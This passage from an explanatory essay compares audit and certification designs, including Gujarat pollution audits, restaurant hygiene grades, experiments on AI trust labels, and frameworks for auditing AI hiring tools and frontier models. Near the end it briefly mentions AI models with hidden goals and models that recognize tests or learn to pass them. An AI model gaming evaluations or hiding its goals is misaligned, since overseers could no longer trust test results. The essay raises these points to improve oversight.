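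The parts probably also depend on one another. If nobody rechecked their work, auditors could take the higher pay without doing better work. Rechecks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would attract clients. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus made auditors more truthful. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but when the bonus began, it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. However, something else could have changed at the start of that year.

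### Restaurant hygiene grades

Unlike a CE mark, a restaurant grade can show customers a bad inspection result. Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades to restaurants in January 1998. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, that customers had become more responsive to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen 20% relative to the rest of California.

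If all three findings are right, the grades both guided people's trust and made restaurants safer. Nearly 30 places have since adopted grades, from New York City to South Korea. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials and commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates it identified over adopting grades.

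Ho and colleagues had accepted the finding themselves. They were planning a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle when they realized even a 20% fall in hospital admissions would be hard to detect there. To find out why a fall of that size had been detectable in Los Angeles, they extended the hospital data from five years to more than twenty and added figures on illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report.

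The longer record showed a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California that peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from one large egg ranch. Salmonella then declined throughout the region, whether or not a county had introduced restaurant grades. Between 1997 and 1998, the reported rate fell from 20.0 to 16.1 cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and from 20.3 to 12.0 in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

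Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. The effect disappeared when they compared Los Angeles with these counties, which had been through the same outbreak, and corrected a flaw in the statistical model. The original model had assumed that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but food-borne illnesses were falling there while the others were rising.

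Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that their original conclusion stood. Admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of California, but Jin and Leslie agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which is the better comparison because it allows for the outbreak. Grades in Los Angeles might also have made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner, which would hide a real benefit, but Ho and colleagues looked for such spillovers and found no significant sign.

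Grades may still be useful. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, so one outbreak could hide a modest improvement. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues noted that even the better research designs could miss a substantial effect. They also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers. People may well have paid attention to the grades, but nobody has shown that fewer of them fell ill as a result.

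### Grade inflation

Restaurant inspection scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors grade more leniently. In *Fudging the nudge* (2012), Ho studied grade inflation in San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947. Ho also found that New York City inspectors scored restaurants so inconsistently that the grades were unreliable.

Suppose 60 of 100 restaurants are clean. Strict inspectors give an A to 55 of the clean ones and 5 of the dirty ones, so a restaurant with an A has a 92% chance of being clean. If the inspectors become lenient and give an A to all 60 clean restaurants and 35 of the dirty ones, that chance falls to 63%, barely better than the 60% chance for a restaurant chosen at random. The average grade has still gone up, and customers who remember what an A used to mean will trust it too much.

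Restaurant inspectors have an understandable reason to be lenient. Before grading, a harsh score led to paperwork, but a C posted in the window can drive customers away, and the inspector has to record it in front of the owner. Ho recommends publishing detailed inspection data so that outsiders can check how well the system works. A researcher could then notice, for instance, that one inspector gives twice as many A grades as colleagues in the same neighborhood.

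Where customers see a bad result also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A warning shown only for restaurants with poor scores reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second one, which suggests they cleaned up, though inspectors who felt sorry for the owners could also have scored them more leniently.

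### AI labels that can lower trust

Most AI certificates in earlier experiments worked like a CE mark, which a product either has or lacks. The psychologist Christina Pfeuffer has tested labels with three levels, which can also show that a product did badly.

In the first study, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one for data security and privacy. The higher the level on the label, the more they trusted the product and the less anxious they felt about it. Text labels led to more trust than traffic-light labels, but people were willing to pay a larger premium for a better level when they saw the traffic light.

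The second study, Pfeuffer (2026), *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, was more realistic. Its 100 participants, all German speakers in Germany or Austria, saw pictures of products with brand logos and sometimes an advertising slogan. The label was a green, yellow or red light showing how well the product met seven European Commission criteria for trustworthy AI. A green light raised trust compared with no label, and a red light lowered it. Willingness to use the product followed the same pattern. The slogans made no difference, and the color of the light did not affect opinions of the brand.

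Pfeuffer paired the colors with the products at random, so a fridge with a green light was no safer than one with a red light. A lax certifier's green light could therefore be just as persuasive as a careful one's. Adding a red light to a label can lower trust in bad products, but only if someone makes sure those products get it.

In both studies, people trusted a product with no label about as much as one with the middle level. A company that expects a red light therefore has a reason to avoid a voluntary label, since people would trust its product more without one.

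Pfeuffer argues that multi-level labels should be compulsory because participants did not assume that a company without a label had something to hide, even in the second study, where products with and without labels appeared in the same session. A well-known economic argument predicts that they would. If disclosure is free and buyers can verify it, the best companies will disclose their results, the next best will do so to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and eventually buyers will become suspicious of any company without a label. In the British experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people did think less of an unlabeled system, but the researchers had pointed out that it had not received a certificate.

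### Choosing among poor AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) made wrong choices cost participants money, whereas Pfeuffer's participants had nothing to lose by trusting the wrong fridge. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin mark was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

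Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score from testing. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the poor ones, which did well in tests and badly in use because of flaws in the data behind them.

| Poor systems among the ten | Systems with a high score that were good | Extra coins per ten decisions when people saw scores |
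|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 (88%) | 36 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 24 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 8 (possibly chance) |

The scores did not detectably change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems when they delegated. The benefit was largest when most systems were good and faded when most were poor, because most high-scoring systems were then poor ones that had tested well. An accurate test score can mislead people if it does not reflect an important flaw.

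People who saw no scores learned little from experience, although they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. They overestimated the number of poor systems when three of the ten were poor and underestimated it when six or nine were. The systems changed after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it. People who use AI products that change often may have the same problem.

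Another 30 participants faced nine poor systems but also saw the quality of each system's data, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty. They earned far more than people who saw only accuracy scores, but still delegated just 57.7% of their decisions, so the information helped them avoid poor systems much more than it persuaded them to rely on the good one. Erlei and colleagues had expected people to be right only about 55% of the time on their own. They calculated that participants lost an average of 147 coins, or about five right answers out of 30, by making so many decisions themselves. Some participants may have been overconfident, and others may have preferred to stay in control.

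### Five questions about a certificate

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any audit, mark or label for AI:

1. Who chooses and pays the checker? Gujarat's auditors told the truth more often when the plants did neither.
2. Who rechecks the work? Without rechecks, a checker can invent readings or gradually become more lenient.
3. Do bad results become public? If companies can hide them, people may treat a poor product as an average one.
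4. Does the approval expire, and can anyone withdraw it? Software changes after a test, and a bad result changes little if it has no consequences.
5. Does the label show what nobody tested? A high test score made some of the worst systems in the market experiment look good.

The table applies the questions to the main AI arrangements.

| | New York City bias audits | EU recruitment tools, from December 2027 | Illinois audits, from 2028 | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
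|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | The employer | The maker checks its own tool | The developer | Anthropic, which controls access |
| Who rechecks? | The city, mainly after complaints | National authorities, if they inspect | Unclear until the audits begin | Nobody, where the evidence is secret |
| Do bad results become public? | They should, but employers can hide them | No, the mark shows only a pass | Yes, developers must publish audit results | Yes, with redactions |
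| Does approval expire, or can anyone withdraw it? | Yearly audit, but no pass mark | New check after a major change, and authorities can order removal | Yearly audit, but no license to lose | No approval to withdraw, and METR cannot stop a release |
| Does the result show what nobody tested? | Not clearly enough for applicants | No | Depends on the auditor | Yes, METR describes the limits |

All four designs let the company choose who checks it. METR's reviews are the most open about their limits, but they also depend most on the company's goodwill. The EU's rules are nearly the opposite, since authorities can remove a bad product but the public sees only the letters "CE".

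New York City could copy most of the Gujarat experiment without new research. It could charge each employer that uses a covered tool a fixed fee, assign an auditor at random, and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the results from the same records. Rechecking these results would be easier than measuring pollution twice, because hiring records do not change between visits. This design would not help with employers that claim the law does not cover them, or with applicants whose race or sex is missing from the records.

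### Costs and objections

Independent checking costs more. The fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, but a government would need a tax or a levy. Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but called the figures far from definitive. A similar calculation for frontier AI would require knowing how much harm an audit would prevent.

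Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organizations can evaluate the most capable AI models. A new evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems, so changing evaluators every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in markets with this problem. A regulator could, for instance, appoint an evaluator for three years, as long as the company had no say in the appointment or its renewal.

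Rechecks and published results raise more serious security concerns for frontier AI than for factories. A college in Gujarat could take a sample from a pipe, but an AI evaluator may need to see unreleased models and the company's defenses. Each extra person with access increases the risk of theft or a leak, and a recheck could double the number of people with access. Publishing a bad result might also show attackers a system's weaknesses. These are good reasons to have the second evaluator work on the company's premises, or to delay technical details until the company has fixed the fault. They are weaker reasons to keep the overall verdict secret, because the public can learn that a model failed a security test without learning how to break into it.

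The hardest problem, which Cotra raised, is that there are no settled ways to measure some of the most important risks. Gujarat could pay auditors for accuracy because two competent people who test the same wastewater should get similar readings. But two competent evaluators could honestly disagree about whether an AI has hidden goals, and neither could prove the other wrong. A bonus for matching a second evaluator's opinion would then reward auditors for guessing what that evaluator would say.

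Three-level labels have the same difficulty. Pfeuffer did not specify the score needed for a green light, reasoning that objective criteria for grading an AI product do not yet exist. A single color for privacy, fairness and safety combined would also hide which one a product had failed. Until better measures exist, a narrow statement would be more honest than a color. A label could report that version 3.1 of a hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.91 for women in March, and that nobody had tested it on applicants with disabilities.

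Companies can also prepare for a test they know is coming. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor would visit and could run their filters harder that day, so it mattered that the colleges came unannounced. AI tests have a similar weakness, since a model may recognize a test or have learned to pass it. Secret questions and surprise checks would help, but evaluators would have to replace questions as they leaked.

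Even a good design may weaken over time. The Gujarat experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors. Paying a third group to check the rechecks would create the same risk. Publishing the original readings, as Ho recommends for restaurant inspections, would let outsiders look for suspicious patterns, such as many results just below the limit.
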